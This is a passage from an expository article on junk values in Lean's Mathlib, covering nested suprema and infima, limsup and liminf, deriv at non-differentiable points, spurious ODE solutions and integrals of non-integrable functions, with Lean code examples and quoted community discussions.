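  norm_num at h3
```

### The nested index in ⨆ x ∈ S, f x

A supremum can also be wrong when the set is nonempty and bounded. The notation `⨆ x ∈ S, f x` looks like the supremum of f over S. In Lean it abbreviates two suprema, one inside the other:

```text
⨆ x, ⨆ (_ : x ∈ S), f x
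```

The outer supremum runs over every x in the type, including those outside S, and the inner one runs over the proofs that x is in S. Lean treats a proposition as a type whose elements are its proofs, and it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. So the inner index set has one element if x is in S and none otherwise.

Take S = {1} as a set of real numbers, and let f be −5 everywhere. The supremum of f over S should be −5.

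1. At x = 1, the inner supremum has one index, so it equals f(1) = −5.
2. At any other x, the inner supremum has no indices. It is the supremum of the empty set, which is 0.
3. The outer supremum therefore runs over the values −5 and 0.
4. The larger of these is 0, so the result is 0.

Infima of positive functions go wrong in the same way. If S = {1} and f is the constant function 5, the inner infimum is 5 at x = 1 and 0 elsewhere, so `⨅ x ∈ S, f x` is 0 instead of 5.

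Mathlib's lemmas `cbiSup_eq_of_not_forall` and `cbiInf_eq_of_not_forall` give the general formulas when at least one x lies outside S. The nested supremum then equals max(A, 0), where A is the supremum of f over S, and the nested infimum equals min(B, 0), where B is the infimum of f over S. If S contains every element of the type, no empty index set arises and both results are correct.

In practice the nested infimum is more dangerous than the nested supremum, because many quantities in analysis are nonnegative. For a nonnegative f that is bounded on S, the nested supremum is right, since A is at least 0. The nested infimum is 0 for every nonnegative f as soon as some x lies outside S. For example, the distance from a point p to S, written as `⨅ y ∈ S, |p - y|`, is then 0 for every p. A theorem that concludes "the distance is 0" is therefore trivial, and a theorem that assumes "f has a positive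 infimum on [0, 1]" is vacuous, because an infimum written this way is never positive.

Lean users have run into this problem repeatedly. In *Having trouble with infi*, Joe (2019) tried to prove that if the infimum of f over a nonempty set K is less than a, then f(w) < a for some w in K. The claim "should be obvious", but Joe could not prove it. Joe then found that the infimum of the constant 1 over a nonempty K, which should be 1, was provably 0. This refutes the original claim, because with f = 1 and a = 1/2, the infimum is less than a but no value of f is.

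Eric Wieser made a similar discovery while working on maxima over finite sets. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2021), he wrote in a code comment that the notation "means the wrong thing" and asked whether it was completely unusable in types like ℝ. In a later discussion of natural numbers in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), David Loeffler proved that the nested notation gives 0 as the infimum of all n with 0 < n < 10, although most mathematicians would answer 1. Wieser agreed that there was a "footgun", and Johan Commelin added that the notation essentially never gives a useful infimum unless the set contains the least element.

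For natural numbers, the nested supremum of a bounded function is correct because the supremum of the empty set is 0, the least natural number, and including 0 in a collection of natural numbers cannot raise its maximum. For integers, as for real numbers, the nested supremum can be wrong. Mathlib's documentation gives an integer example where the supremum should be −1 but comes out as 0. Elsewhere, Mathlib describes indexed suprema over sets in such types as "badly-behaved".

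In a type with infinity, the notation has its textbook meaning. This matters in the quantum theorem of Meiburg and colleagues, whose statement contains a nested infimum of relative entropy over the "free" states, a designated subset of all quantum states. Their relative entropy takes values in [0, ∞], so each state outside the subset contributes ∞ and has no effect on the infimum. If relative entropy took real values, each of those states would contribute 0. Since relative entropy is never negative, the infimum and the limit in the theorem would then both be 0 whenever some state was not free, even if every relative entropy involved were finite.

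The following code checks the two examples with S = {1}. The last line takes the supremum over the elements of S directly and gives the right answer.

```lean
example : (⨆ x ∈ ({1} : Set ℝ), (-5 : ℝ)) = 0 := by
  apply le_antisymm
  · exact Real.iSup_nonpos fun x => Real.iSup_nonpos fun _ => by norm_num
  · exact Real.iSup_nonneg' ⟨0, by simp⟩

example : (⨅ x ∈ ({1} : Set ℝ), (5 : ℝ)) = 0 := by
  apply le_antisymm
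  · exact Real.iInf_nonpos' ⟨0, by simp⟩
  · exact Real.iInf_nonneg fun x => Real.iInf_nonneg fun _ => by norm_num

example : (⨆ _ : ({1} : Set ℝ), (-5 : ℝ)) = -5 := ciSup_const
```

### Limsup and liminf

The limsup of a bounded sequence is the largest number that some subsequence converges to, and the liminf is the smallest. Mathlib defines them through `sInf` and `sSup`:

- limsup u is the infimum of all a such that u(n) ≤ a for all sufficiently large n.
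- liminf u is the supremum of all a such that a ≤ u(n) for all sufficiently large n.

For u(n) = n, no real number a satisfies n ≤ a for all large n, so the limsup is the infimum of the empty set, which is 0. Every real a satisfies a ≤ n for all large n, so the liminf is the supremum of the whole real line, which is also 0.

| Sequence | Textbook limsup and liminf | Mathlib's limsup and liminf in ℝ |
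|---|---|---|
| n | ∞ and ∞ | 0 and 0 |
| −n | −∞ and −∞ | 0 and 0 |
| (−1)ⁿ · n | ∞ and −∞ | 0 and 0 |
| 5 for even n, n for odd n | ∞ and 5 | 0 and 5 |

A standard theorem says that a sequence whose limsup and liminf both equal L converges to L. In Lean, this is false without a boundedness hypothesis, since the sequence n diverges but its limsup and liminf are both 0. The rule that the liminf is at most the limsup also fails, as the last row of the table shows.

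The root test for series also fails. Under this test, a series with terms aₙ converges if the limsup of |aₙ|^(1/n) is less than 1. If aₙ = nⁿ, the roots are n (for n ≥ 1) and their limsup in Lean is 0, so the hypothesis holds even though the terms grow without bound.

The hypotheses for these laws are `IsBoundedUnder` and `IsCoboundedUnder`. For a limsup, `IsBoundedUnder` means that some real number is an upper bound for all large n, so the set in the definition is nonempty. `IsCoboundedUnder` means that these eventual upper bounds themselves have a lower bound, which excludes sequences such as −n. If u(n) ≤ a for all large n, then limsup u ≤ a, provided that `IsCoboundedUnder` holds. Without this hypothesis the law can fail, since −n is eventually below −1 but its limsup is 0. In a complete lattice such as `EReal`, Lean supplies both hypotheses automatically.

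Many textbooks instead define the limsup as the infimum over n of the supremum of u(k) for k ≥ n. Mathlib's documentation explains that this formula would not work in ℝ because a function can be unbounded overall but bounded from some point on, and then the early suprema are junk. For example, the limsup of 3 + 1/x as x goes to ∞ should be 3. The supremum over x ≥ c is 3 + 1/c for c > 0, but for c ≤ 0 the function is unbounded on that range and the supremum is 0, so the infimum over all c would be 0. Mathlib's definition gives 3 because it considers only eventual bounds.

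```lean
open Filter in
example : limsup (fun n : ℕ => (n : ℝ)) atTop = 0 := by
  have h : {a : ℝ | ∀ᶠ n : ℕ in atTop, (n : ℝ) ≤ a} = ∅ := by
    ext a
    simp only [Set.mem_setOf_eq, Set.mem_empty_iff_false, iff_false]
    intro ha
    obtain ⟨n, hn, hn'⟩ :=
      (ha.and (tendsto_natCast_atTop_atTop.eventually_gt_atTop a)).exists
    linarith
  rw [limsup_eq]
  exact (congrArg sInf h).trans Real.sInf_empty
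```

### How to state a supremum safely

The simplest way to state that a set s has supremum a is the predicate `IsLUB s a`, which means that a is an upper bound of s and that every upper bound of s is at least a. This is the textbook definition, and *Analysis.Section_5_5*, part of a Lean companion to Terence Tao's analysis textbook, states least upper bounds this way. No guard is necessary in ℝ, because `IsLUB s a` is false for every a if s is unbounded above, and so has no upper bound, or empty, and so has no least one. `IsGLB` does the same for infima. The lemma `IsLUB.csSup_eq` takes a proof from `IsLUB s a` to `sSup s = a`. The lemma for the other direction, `isLUB_csSup`, requires s to be nonempty and bounded above.

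For a maximum, the right predicate is `IsGreatest s a`, which means that a is an upper bound and also belongs to s. The interval (0, 1) has supremum 1 but no maximum, so `sSup s = 1` is too weak to express "the maximum is 1", even though it passes the nonzero test. A competition problem that asks for the greatest value of x(1 − x) should use `IsGreatest`:

```lean
example : IsGreatest (Set.range fun x : ℝ => x * (1 - x)) (1 / 4) := by
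  constructor
  · exact ⟨1 / 2, by norm_num⟩
  · rintro _ ⟨x, rfl⟩
    show x * (1 - x) ≤ 1 / 4
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1 / 2)]
```

When a statement needs the supremum as a number, for instance inside a longer formula, it can include `s.Nonempty` and `BddAbove s` as hypotheses, or in the conclusion if the theorem is supposed to establish them. To express only that f is at most 1, it is simpler to write "for all x, f x ≤ 1" than to use a supremum.

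A supremum over a subset S of a type can be written `⨆ x : S, f x` instead of `⨆ x ∈ S, f x`. The index x then ranges over the subtype of elements of S, so nothing outside S contributes. Wieser used this form in his repair. The other guards remain necessary, and the result is still 0 if S is empty or f is unbounded on S.

A type with infinity, such as `EReal`, handles all these cases, but the conversion has to come before the supremum. Nakade (2023), in *supremum is real or infinite*, asked how to express that a supremum is either a real number or infinite, and was confused that `sSup` returned a real number by default. The result of `sSup` has the same type as the set's elements. For {1, 2, 3, ...} as a set of reals, `sSup` gives 0, and converting that result to `EReal` still gives 0. Converting each element to `EReal` first gives ∞. So for a real-valued f, `(⨆ x, (f x : EReal)) < ⊤` holds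 exactly when f is bounded above, where ⊤ is Lean's symbol for the largest element.

Mario Carneiro also suggested `WithTop ℝ`, which adds only ∞ to the real numbers, but noted that the empty set makes both infinities possible. Mathlib guarantees a least upper bound for every nonempty set in `WithTop ℝ`.

These types make proofs harder. Subtraction no longer cancels addition when ∞ is involved, and the conversion back to ℝ sends ∞ to 0, which is another junk value. Meiburg and colleagues also had to move infima between probabilities, real numbers and complex numbers, and each change of type needed a proof that the orderings were compatible and the sets suitably bounded.

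## Derivatives of functions that are not differentiable

Mathlib's `deriv` returns 0 wherever a function has no derivative. For example, the graph of |x| has a corner at 0, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1, and `deriv` returns 0 there. This value is a default rather than the average of the two slopes, since x + |x| has slopes 0 and 2 on the two sides of 0 and its `deriv` at 0 is also 0. The `deriv` of √x at 0 is 0 too, even though the graph becomes vertical as x approaches 0 from the right.

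### From fderiv to deriv

Mathlib builds `deriv` on the Fréchet derivative, which works in any number of dimensions. In Mathlib's *The Fréchet derivative*, the derivative of f at x is a continuous linear map f' that satisfies

f(x + h) = f(x) + f'(h) + o(h),

where o(h) is an error that becomes negligible compared with h as h tends to 0. The function `fderiv ℝ f x` returns this map if it exists, and the zero map otherwise.

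For a function of one real variable, the linear map is h ↦ m · h, where m is the ordinary slope. Its value at h = 1 is m, so Mathlib's *One-dimensional derivatives* defines `deriv f x` as `fderiv ℝ f x 1`. If f has no derivative at x, `fderiv ℝ f x` is the zero map, so `deriv f x` is 0.

The lemma `deriv_zero_of_not_differentiableAt` states that `deriv f x` is 0 if f is not differentiable at x. Its contrapositive, `differentiableAt_of_deriv_ne_zero`, states that f is differentiable at x if `deriv f x` is nonzero. When `deriv f x` is 0, f may or may not be differentiable at x, but `HasDerivAt f 0 x` holds only if f is differentiable there with derivative 0.

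### A junk zero between two real ones

Josephson (2024), in *Junk values in differentiation*, suggested a function for a Lean course in which junk and genuine zeros of the derivative appear side by side:

f(x) = x² / (x − 1).

By the quotient rule, the derivative of f(x) = x² / (x − 1) is x(x − 2) / (x − 1)² wherever x ≠ 1. It is 0 at x = 0, where f has a local maximum, and at x = 2, where f has a local minimum. On paper, f is undefined at 1, but in Mathlib f(1) = 1/0 = 0. Even with this value, f is not continuous at 1. If it were, f(x) · (x − 1) would tend to 0 as x tends to 1, but for x ≠ 1 this product is x², which tends to 1. So f is not differentiable at 1, and `deriv f 1` is 0.

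A textbook exercise might ask for all x with f'(x) = 0, and the answer is {0, 2}. In Lean, the set of x with `deriv f x = 0` is {0, 1, 2}, so a formal statement with the textbook's answer is false. Adding the condition x ≠ 1 makes it true.

Eric Wieser replied with most of a Lean proof that `deriv f x` equals (x − 2)x / (x − 1)² for every x, including 1. At 1 the formula gives −1/0, which is 0 in Lean, and `deriv f 1` is also 0 because f is not differentiable there. His proof left out the step showing that f is not differentiable at 1, but the product argument above supplies it.

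Many calculus textbooks define a critical point as a point of the domain where the derivative is 0 or does not exist. For a function defined on the whole real line, the critical points are exactly the points where `deriv f x = 0`. The mismatch in Josephson's example occurs because 1 is outside the function's domain on paper but inside it in Lean.

### Derivatives within a set

`fderivWithin` and `derivWithin` use only the points of a chosen set s to measure how f changes near x, so they can express one-sided derivatives. For |x| at 0, `derivWithin` returns 1 within [0, ∞) and −1 within (−∞, 0], while `deriv` returns 0.

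Because of this difference, a differentiability hypothesis may not rule out junk values of `deriv`. The hypothesis `DifferentiableOn ℝ f (Set.Icc 0 1)` means that f is differentiable within [0, 1] at every point of [0, 1]. The function |x| satisfies it, because only the right-hand slope counts at 0, but its `deriv` at 0 is a junk value. A theorem that assumes `DifferentiableOn` on a closed interval should use `derivWithin` at the endpoints, or use `deriv` only in the interior, where the two agree.

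A more unusual problem occurs at an isolated point of s, where s contains no other points nearby. Steinitz was puzzled that Lean accepted a proof that x and −x have the same derivative at 0 within the set {0}, since their ordinary slopes are 1 and −1. But {0} has no other points from which to approach 0, so the error condition in the definition holds automatically, and every linear map is a derivative of every function there. Mathlib defines `fderivWithin` to be 0 whenever the zero map is one of the derivatives, so it returns 0 for both functions.

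Wieser asked in the same thread whether this 0 was a junk value at all, since a derivative does exist. Winston Yin answered that the existence of a derivative within {0} is genuine, but the choice of 0 is junk. The predicate form gives no protection here, because `HasDerivWithinAt f c {0} 0` is true for every f and every c.

`derivWithin` also returns 0 when x is outside the closure of s, for instance at x = 5 when s = [0, 1]. In one dimension, a nonzero value of `derivWithin` rules out all these cases, because Mathlib contains proofs that the value is 0 whenever f is not differentiable within s at x or x is not an accumulation point of s.

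In higher dimensions a nonzero value is less informative. Let f(x, y) = x on the plane, and let s be the horizontal axis. Vertical changes in f don't matter within s, so for every real c the map (h, k) ↦ h + c · k is a derivative of f within s at the origin. None of these maps is zero, so `fderivWithin` uses `Classical.choose` to pick one, and nobody can prove which c it picked. Mathlib includes a proof that any two candidates agree on the tangent cone, the set of directions from which s approaches the point, but they can differ in other directions.

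The hypothesis `UniqueDiffWithinAt` prevents this problem by ensuring that s contains enough directions near x to determine the derivative. The condition holds at every point of an open set and, in one dimension, at every point of an interval with more than one point. Similarly, *Analysis I, Section 10.3*, from the Lean companion to Tao's textbook, assumes in its theorem on derivatives of monotone functions both that f is differentiable within X at x₀ and that X contains other points arbitrarily close to x₀.

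### Theorems that need no differentiability

Some theorems about derivatives remain true in Lean without the differentiability hypothesis, and Mathlib usually omits it from them. This works because the derivative of a non-differentiable function is 0 by definition, as noted in Mathlib's *Local extrema of differentiable functions*.

The simplest example is Fermat's theorem that the derivative is 0 at a local maximum or minimum. Mathlib's `IsLocalExtr.deriv_eq_zero` assumes only that f has a local extremum at a. The usual proof applies if f is differentiable at a, and otherwise `deriv f a = 0` holds because the junk value is 0. For example, |x| has a minimum at 0 but isn't differentiable there, so its `deriv` at 0 is 0.

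Rolle's theorem says that if f is continuous on [a, b], differentiable on (a, b) and f(a) = f(b), then f'(c) = 0 for some c between a and b. On paper, |x| on [−1, 1] shows why differentiability matters, since its slope is never 0. In Lean, c = 0 satisfies the conclusion, and `exists_deriv_eq_zero` has no differentiability hypothesis. The proof has two parts:

1. A continuous function with f(a) = f(b) has a local maximum or minimum somewhere in (a, b). Mathlib's *Rolle's Theorem (topological part)* proves this without using derivatives.
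2. At that point `deriv f` is 0, by Fermat's theorem in the form above.

Mathlib's *Rolle's Theorem* includes a version, `exists_deriv_eq_zero'`, that also drops the continuity assumption and requires only that f tend to the same limit at both ends of the interval. One example is f(x) = x for x < 1/2 and f(x) = x − 1 for x ≥ 1/2, on the interval (0, 1). This function tends to 0 at both ends, and its slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump. The theorem still holds because `deriv f (1/2)` is 0. In general, the ordinary theorem applies if f is differentiable throughout the interval, and otherwise any point where f is not differentiable satisfies the conclusion.

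The Lean community's tutorial chapter *Differential Calculus* remarks that understanding such statements "requires knowing the precise definition of deriv". Lean's Rolle theorem gives the classical result for differentiable functions. For other functions, the point it gives may be one, such as a corner, where `deriv` is zero only because the function is not differentiable there.

A function f is strictly increasing if `deriv f x > 0` for every x (`strictMono_of_deriv_pos`). The theorem needs no separate differentiability hypothesis because `deriv f x` is 0 wherever f is not differentiable, so a positive derivative implies differentiability. Mathlib's *Mean value theorem* gives this explanation beside the theorem. Similarly, f is strictly decreasing if its derivative is negative everywhere.

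The version for an interval, `strictMonoOn_of_deriv_pos`, does assume continuity, because the derivative condition covers only the interior. For example, let f(x) = x for x < 1 and f(1) = 0. Its derivative is 1 on (0, 1), but f is not increasing on [0, 1].

### Theorems that do need it

If we weaken "positive" to "nonnegative", the junk value 0 satisfies the hypothesis, so the theorem must also assume differentiability. The table lists four Mathlib theorems that make this assumption and, for each, a counterexample to the version without it.

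| Theorem | Lemma | Counterexample without differentiability |
|---|---|---|
| if deriv f ≥ 0 everywhere, then f never decreases | `monotone_of_deriv_nonneg` | f = 1 for x < 0 and 0 for x ≥ 0 |
| if deriv f = 0 everywhere, then f is constant | `is_const_of_deriv_eq_zero` | f = 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0 |
| if −C ≤ deriv f ≤ C everywhere, then f changes by at most C times the change in x | `lipschitzWith_of_nnnorm_deriv_le` | f = 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0 |
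| some c in (a, b) has deriv f c = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) | `exists_deriv_eq_slope` | the absolute value on [−1, 2] |

The first three counterexamples are step functions. A step function is constant on each side of its jump and discontinuous there, so its `deriv` is 0 everywhere.

Mathlib proves that, for every real C, if f is differentiable and `deriv f x > C` for every x, then f(y) − f(x) > C · (y − x) whenever x < y. If C ≥ 0, the differentiability assumption is redundant by the nonzero test, because `deriv f x` is never 0. For C = −1 the assumption is needed. The step function that falls from 1 to 0 at x = 0 satisfies `deriv f x = 0 > −1` everywhere, but it falls by 1 between −0.1 and 0.1, while the theorem's conclusion would require a fall of less than 0.2.

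The last row of the table is the mean value theorem. For |x| on [−1, 2], the average slope is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, but `deriv` only takes the values −1, 0 and 1. The failure may seem surprising, because textbooks derive this theorem from Rolle's theorem, which does hold here. The usual derivation goes as follows:

1. Subtract a line with the average slope. This gives h(x) = |x| − x/3, and h(−1) = h(2) = 4/3.
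2. Apply Rolle's theorem to h. Lean's version gives c = 0, where h has its minimum and `deriv h 0 = 0`.
3. Conclude that `deriv h 0` is `deriv f 0` − 1/3, so `deriv f 0` = 1/3.

Step 3 is wrong in Lean, because `deriv f 0` is 0. The step uses the rule for the derivative of a difference, which requires both functions to be differentiable.

### The sum rule fails for |x| and x − |x|

In Mathlib, `deriv (f + g) x` equals `deriv f x + deriv g x` if f and g are both differentiable at x (`deriv_add`). The Lean community tutorial prompts readers to think of a counterexample without these assumptions. One is f(x) = |x| and g(x) = x − |x|, at x = 0.

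- f is not differentiable at 0, so `deriv f 0` is 0.
- g is 2x for x < 0 and 0 for x ≥ 0. Its slopes at 0 are 2 and 0, so `deriv g 0` is also 0.
- f(x) + g(x) = x, whose derivative at 0 is 1.

The sum rule would give 1 = 0 + 0. In Lean, both zeros follow from Fermat's theorem, because f has a minimum at 0 and g has a maximum there. This avoids proving that either function is non-differentiable.

```lean
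import Mathlib

-- false statement: the sum rule without differentiability
example : ¬ ∀ f g : ℝ → ℝ,
    deriv (fun x => f x + g x) 0 = deriv f 0 + deriv g 0 := by
  intro h
  have hf : deriv (fun x : ℝ => |x|) 0 = 0 := by
    have hmin : IsLocalMin (fun x : ℝ => |x|) 0 :=
      Filter.Eventually.of_forall fun x => by simp
    exact hmin.deriv_eq_zero
  have hg : deriv (fun x : ℝ => x - |x|) 0 = 0 := by
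    have hmax : IsLocalMax (fun x : ℝ => x - |x|) 0 :=
      Filter.Eventually.of_forall fun x => by simp [le_abs_self]
    exact hmax.deriv_eq_zero
  have hsum : deriv (fun x : ℝ => |x| + (x - |x|)) 0 = 1 := by
    have he : (fun x : ℝ => |x| + (x - |x|)) = fun x => x := by
      funext x
      ring
    rw [he]
    exact (hasDerivAt_id' 0).deriv
  have h1 : deriv (fun x : ℝ => |x| + (x - |x|)) 0 =
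      deriv (fun x : ℝ => |x|) 0 + deriv (fun x : ℝ => x - |x|) 0 :=
    h (fun x => |x|) (fun x => x - |x|)
  linarith
```

The sum rule can also fail if only one of the two functions is non-differentiable. For |x| + x at 0, the derivative of the sum is 0, because the sum has a corner there, but the sum of the derivatives is 0 + 1 = 1.

### The Cantor function

The step functions in the table are discontinuous, but even a continuous function whose `deriv` is zero everywhere need not be constant. The Cantor function is a counterexample. By a classical theorem, such a function is constant if it is differentiable outside a countable set.

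The Cantor set is the set of points that remain in the interval [0, 1] after removing its open middle third, (1/3, 2/3), then the open middle third of each remaining interval, and so on forever. After n steps, 2ⁿ closed intervals remain, each of length 1/3ⁿ.

The Cantor function c is continuous and rises from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing, but it is constant on every removed interval. It equals 1/2 on (1/3, 2/3), 1/4 on (1/9, 2/9), 3/4 on (7/9, 8/9), and so on. Over each of the 2ⁿ intervals that remain after n steps, it rises by 1/2ⁿ. We extend c to the whole line by setting it to 0 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right of 1.

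The claim is that `deriv c x = 0` for every x. If x is not in the Cantor set, then c is constant near x, and its derivative is genuinely 0. If x is in the Cantor set, c is not differentiable at x, which we can prove as follows:

1. For every n, x belongs to one of the intervals that remain after n steps. Call it [a, b]. The slope of c from a to b is (1/2ⁿ) / (1/3ⁿ) = (3/2)ⁿ.
2. If x is strictly between a and b, this slope is a weighted average of the slope from a to x and the slope from x to b. The weights are (x − a)/(b − a) and (b − x)/(b − a).
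3. An average cannot exceed both of the numbers that it averages, so at least one of the two slopes is (3/2)ⁿ or more. If x is an endpoint, the slope between x and the other endpoint is exactly (3/2)ⁿ.
4. So for every n there is a point within 1/3ⁿ of x from which the slope to x is at least (3/2)ⁿ. As n grows, these points approach x and the slopes grow without bound.
5. If c had a derivative at x, the slopes would converge to it. They don't, so c is not differentiable at x, and `deriv c x` is 0.

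The point 1/4, which is in the Cantor set, illustrates steps 2 and 3. Here c(1/4) = 1/3. For n = 1 the interval is [0, 1/3], and its slope is 3/2. The slope from 0 to 1/4 is 4/3, which is less than 3/2, and the slope from 1/4 to 1/3 is 2, which is more. The weighted average is (3/4)(4/3) + (1/4)(2) = 3/2.

Step 5 uses the textbook description of a derivative as a limit of slopes. Mathlib contains a proof that this description is equivalent to the definition by linear maps. The limit has to exclude the point x itself, because the slope from x to x is 0/0, which is 0 in Lean.

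The Cantor function c therefore shows that the constancy theorem is false without its differentiability hypothesis, even for continuous functions. The mean value theorem also fails without that hypothesis, since the average slope of c from 0 to 1 is 1 but `deriv c` is always 0. The function −c has `deriv` 0 everywhere and decreases from 0 to −1, so a continuous function with nonnegative `deriv` need not be nondecreasing.

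Assuming that the function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of total length 0, does not help either, because c is differentiable almost everywhere. The intervals that remain after n steps have total length (2/3)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the Cantor set has length 0. Mathlib's *Differentiability of monotone functions* also proves that every monotone function on the real line, including c, is differentiable almost everywhere.

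### Differential equations with false solutions

A differential equation is a condition on an unknown function and its derivative. The logistic equation, a standard model of population growth, is f' = f(1 − f). Its constant solutions are f = 0 and f = 1, and solutions that start between 0 and 1 follow an S-shaped curve that never reaches either value.

Suppose a formal statement expresses the logistic equation as `deriv f x = f x * (1 - f x)` for every x. Let f be the step function that is 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0. Its `deriv` is 0 everywhere, including at x = 0, where f is not differentiable and Mathlib sets `deriv` to 0. The right side is also 0 everywhere, because f(x) is always 0 or 1. So f satisfies the equation in Lean, although in ordinary mathematics a population that starts at 0 can never reach 1.

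```lean
noncomputable def unitStep (x : ℝ) : ℝ := if x < 0 then 0 else 1

theorem unitStep_values (x : ℝ) : unitStep x = 0 ∨ unitStep x = 1 := by
  unfold unitStep
  split_ifs <;> simp

theorem deriv_unitStep (x : ℝ) : deriv unitStep x = 0 := by
  rcases unitStep_values x with hx | hx
  · have hmin : IsLocalMin unitStep x :=
      Filter.Eventually.of_forall fun y => by
        rw [hx]
        rcases unitStep_values y with hy | hy <;> simp [hy]
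    exact hmin.deriv_eq_zero
  · have hmax : IsLocalMax unitStep x :=
      Filter.Eventually.of_forall fun y => by
        rw [hx]
        rcases unitStep_values y with hy | hy <;> simp [hy]
    exact hmax.deriv_eq_zero

-- a false solution of the logistic equation
example (x : ℝ) : deriv unitStep x = unitStep x * (1 - unitStep x) := by
  rcases unitStep_values x with hx | hx <;> simp [deriv_unitStep, hx]

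example : unitStep (-1) = 0 ∧ unitStep 1 = 1 := by
  constructor <;> norm_num [unitStep]
```

The proof that `deriv unitStep x` is 0 uses Fermat's theorem again. Every point where the function is 0 is a minimum, and every point where it is 1 is a maximum. The argument applies to any function that takes only the values 0 and 1, including the function that is 1 at rational numbers and 0 at irrational ones. All such functions satisfy the logistic equation in Lean.

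An initial condition doesn't necessarily remove the false solutions. In ordinary calculus, the equation f' = f with f(0) = 1 has the unique solution eˣ. In Lean, the function f that equals eˣ for x < 1 and 0 for x ≥ 1 is also a solution. For x < 1 it satisfies the equation in the usual sense, and for x > 1 both sides are 0. At 1 the function jumps, so its `deriv` is 0, which equals f(1). The formal statement "if `deriv f = f` and f(0) = 1, then f(x) = eˣ for all x" is therefore false.

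If the equation requires `deriv f x` to be nonzero at some point, then f is differentiable there. A false solution can therefore fail to be differentiable only where the right side of the equation is 0. For f' = 1 + f², the right side is always at least 1, so every function that satisfies the equation is a genuine solution, even without a separate differentiability hypothesis.

When the equation appears in a conclusion, a missing guard can make it possible to prove that a nonexistent solution exists. Consider f' = −f² with f(−1) = −1. On paper, the solution is 1/x for x < 0. It falls without bound as x approaches 0, so no solution exists on the whole line. In Lean, 1/x satisfies the equation at every real number, because at 0 both the function and its `deriv` are 0:

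```lean
example (x : ℝ) : deriv (fun y : ℝ => y⁻¹) x = -((x⁻¹) ^ 2) := by
  rw [deriv_inv, inv_pow]
```

This mistake would be serious in a formal statement about whether solutions exist for all time, because the answer often depends on whether a solution becomes infinite at a finite time. A statement with this mistake could accept as a solution a function that becomes infinite and then starts again after that time.

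### Which smoothness hypotheses repair the equation

For a first-order equation on the whole line, the hypothesis `Differentiable ℝ f` is enough, because `deriv f x` is then the ordinary derivative at every x. It excludes the step function, the truncated exponential and 1/x. An existence theorem has to conclude that some differentiable f satisfies the equation. Stating the equation with `HasDerivAt` instead of `deriv` has the same effect as requiring differentiability separately.

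Mathlib's own uniqueness results include differentiability as a hypothesis. The theorem `eq_of_derivWithin_eq`, in Mathlib's *The mean value inequality and equalities*, shows that two functions differentiable on [a, b] are equal there if they have the same derivative within the interval and the same value at a. In a May 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Buzzard proved that two differentiable functions on the real line with equal derivatives differ by a constant. His proof uses differentiability twice, once to subtract the derivatives and once to conclude that a function with zero derivative is constant.

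One safe way to state a differential equation on an interval [a, b] is to assume that f is continuous on [a, b] and differentiable on (a, b), and to state the equation with `deriv` on (a, b). Without continuity at a, the initial value would not constrain f on (a, b). For example, the function with f(0) = 1 and f(x) = 5eˣ for x > 0 satisfies both f' = f on (0, 1) and the initial condition f(0) = 1.

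For some equations, assuming that f is continuous is enough to rule out spurious solutions. For example, if f is continuous and `deriv f = f` everywhere, then f is a multiple of eˣ. Wherever f is nonzero, `deriv f` is also nonzero, so f is differentiable there. It therefore equals a nonzero multiple of eˣ on any interval where it is nonzero, and such a function can't approach 0 at a finite point. But continuity isn't enough for `deriv f = 0`, because the Cantor function is continuous and satisfies this equation everywhere without being constant. Assuming differentiability is safer than working out whether continuity suffices for a particular equation.

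The correct way to state "f is continuously differentiable" is `ContDiff ℝ 1 f`, which requires f to be differentiable and `deriv f` to be continuous. Assuming only that `deriv f` is continuous doesn't imply that f is differentiable. For the step function, `deriv f` is the constant function 0, which is continuous, but f is not differentiable at the jump.

An equation with second derivatives needs a differentiability hypothesis for each derivative taken. Mathlib's *Iterated derivatives of a function* obtains higher derivatives by repeated differentiation, so a junk value can enter at any stage. In ordinary mathematics, the solutions of f'' = 0 are straight lines, but in Lean the step function also satisfies `deriv (deriv f) x = 0` everywhere. Assuming that f is differentiable excludes the step function, but not the function whose value at x is the area under the Cantor function c from 0 to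 x. The derivative of this function is c, and `deriv c` is 0 everywhere, so it satisfies the equation in Lean. Its graph is not a straight line, since it is flat to the left of 0 and has slope 1 to the right of 1. The hypothesis `ContDiff ℝ 2 f`, which says that f is twice continuously differentiable, excludes both functions. The weaker assumption that f and `deriv f` are both differentiable also works.

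## Integrals of functions that are not integrable

In Mathlib, the integral of 1/x over (1, ∞) is 0. The area under the curve is infinite, so no real number is the correct value. The integral of sin x / x over (0, ∞) is also 0, although calculus textbooks give π/2. Neither function is integrable in Mathlib's sense, which is a stricter condition than the convergence of an improper integral in a calculus course.

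### How Mathlib builds the integral

Mathlib integrates with respect to a measure, which gives each suitable set a size. On the real line the usual measure is length, and in probability theory it is the probability of an event. Mathlib's *Bochner integral* covers functions whose values lie in any complete normed space, and for real-valued functions it agrees with the Lebesgue integral. Mathlib constructs it in four steps:

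1. If a function equals c on a set A and 0 elsewhere, its integral is c times the size of A.
2. A simple function takes only finitely many values, so its integral is a finite sum of such terms. For a function that is 2 on (0, 3], 5 on (3, 4] and 0 elsewhere, the integral is 2 · 3 + 5 · 1 = 11.
3. The distance between two integrable simple functions f and g is the integral of |f − g|. Functions at distance d have integrals that differ by at most d, so the integral is continuous.
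4. Every integrable function is a limit of simple functions in this distance. The integral therefore extends from simple functions to L¹, the space of all integrable functions, in exactly one continuous way.

Functions outside L¹ get the value 0. The full definition, `integral_def`, amounts to this:

```text
if the space of values is complete:
    if f is integrable:
        the integral from step 4
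    else:
        0
else:
    0
```

The outer condition makes no difference for real or complex functions, because ℝ and ℂ are complete. It matters for a space such as the polynomials on [0, 1] with the maximum of |p| as the norm, which is not complete because a sequence of polynomials can converge to a function that is not a polynomial. In Mathlib, every integral with values in that space is 0, even if the function satisfies `Integrable`, so the hypothesis `Integrable f` does not rule out the junk value there.

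If a function's integral is nonzero, the function is integrable. Mathlib states this as `Integrable.of_integral_ne_zero`, and a separate lemma, `integrable_of_integral_eq_one`, covers the case where the integral is 1, which comes up with probability densities.

### What `Integrable` requires

Mathlib's *Integrable functions* defines `Integrable f μ` by two conditions. The function f must be measurable, and the integral of |f| must be finite.

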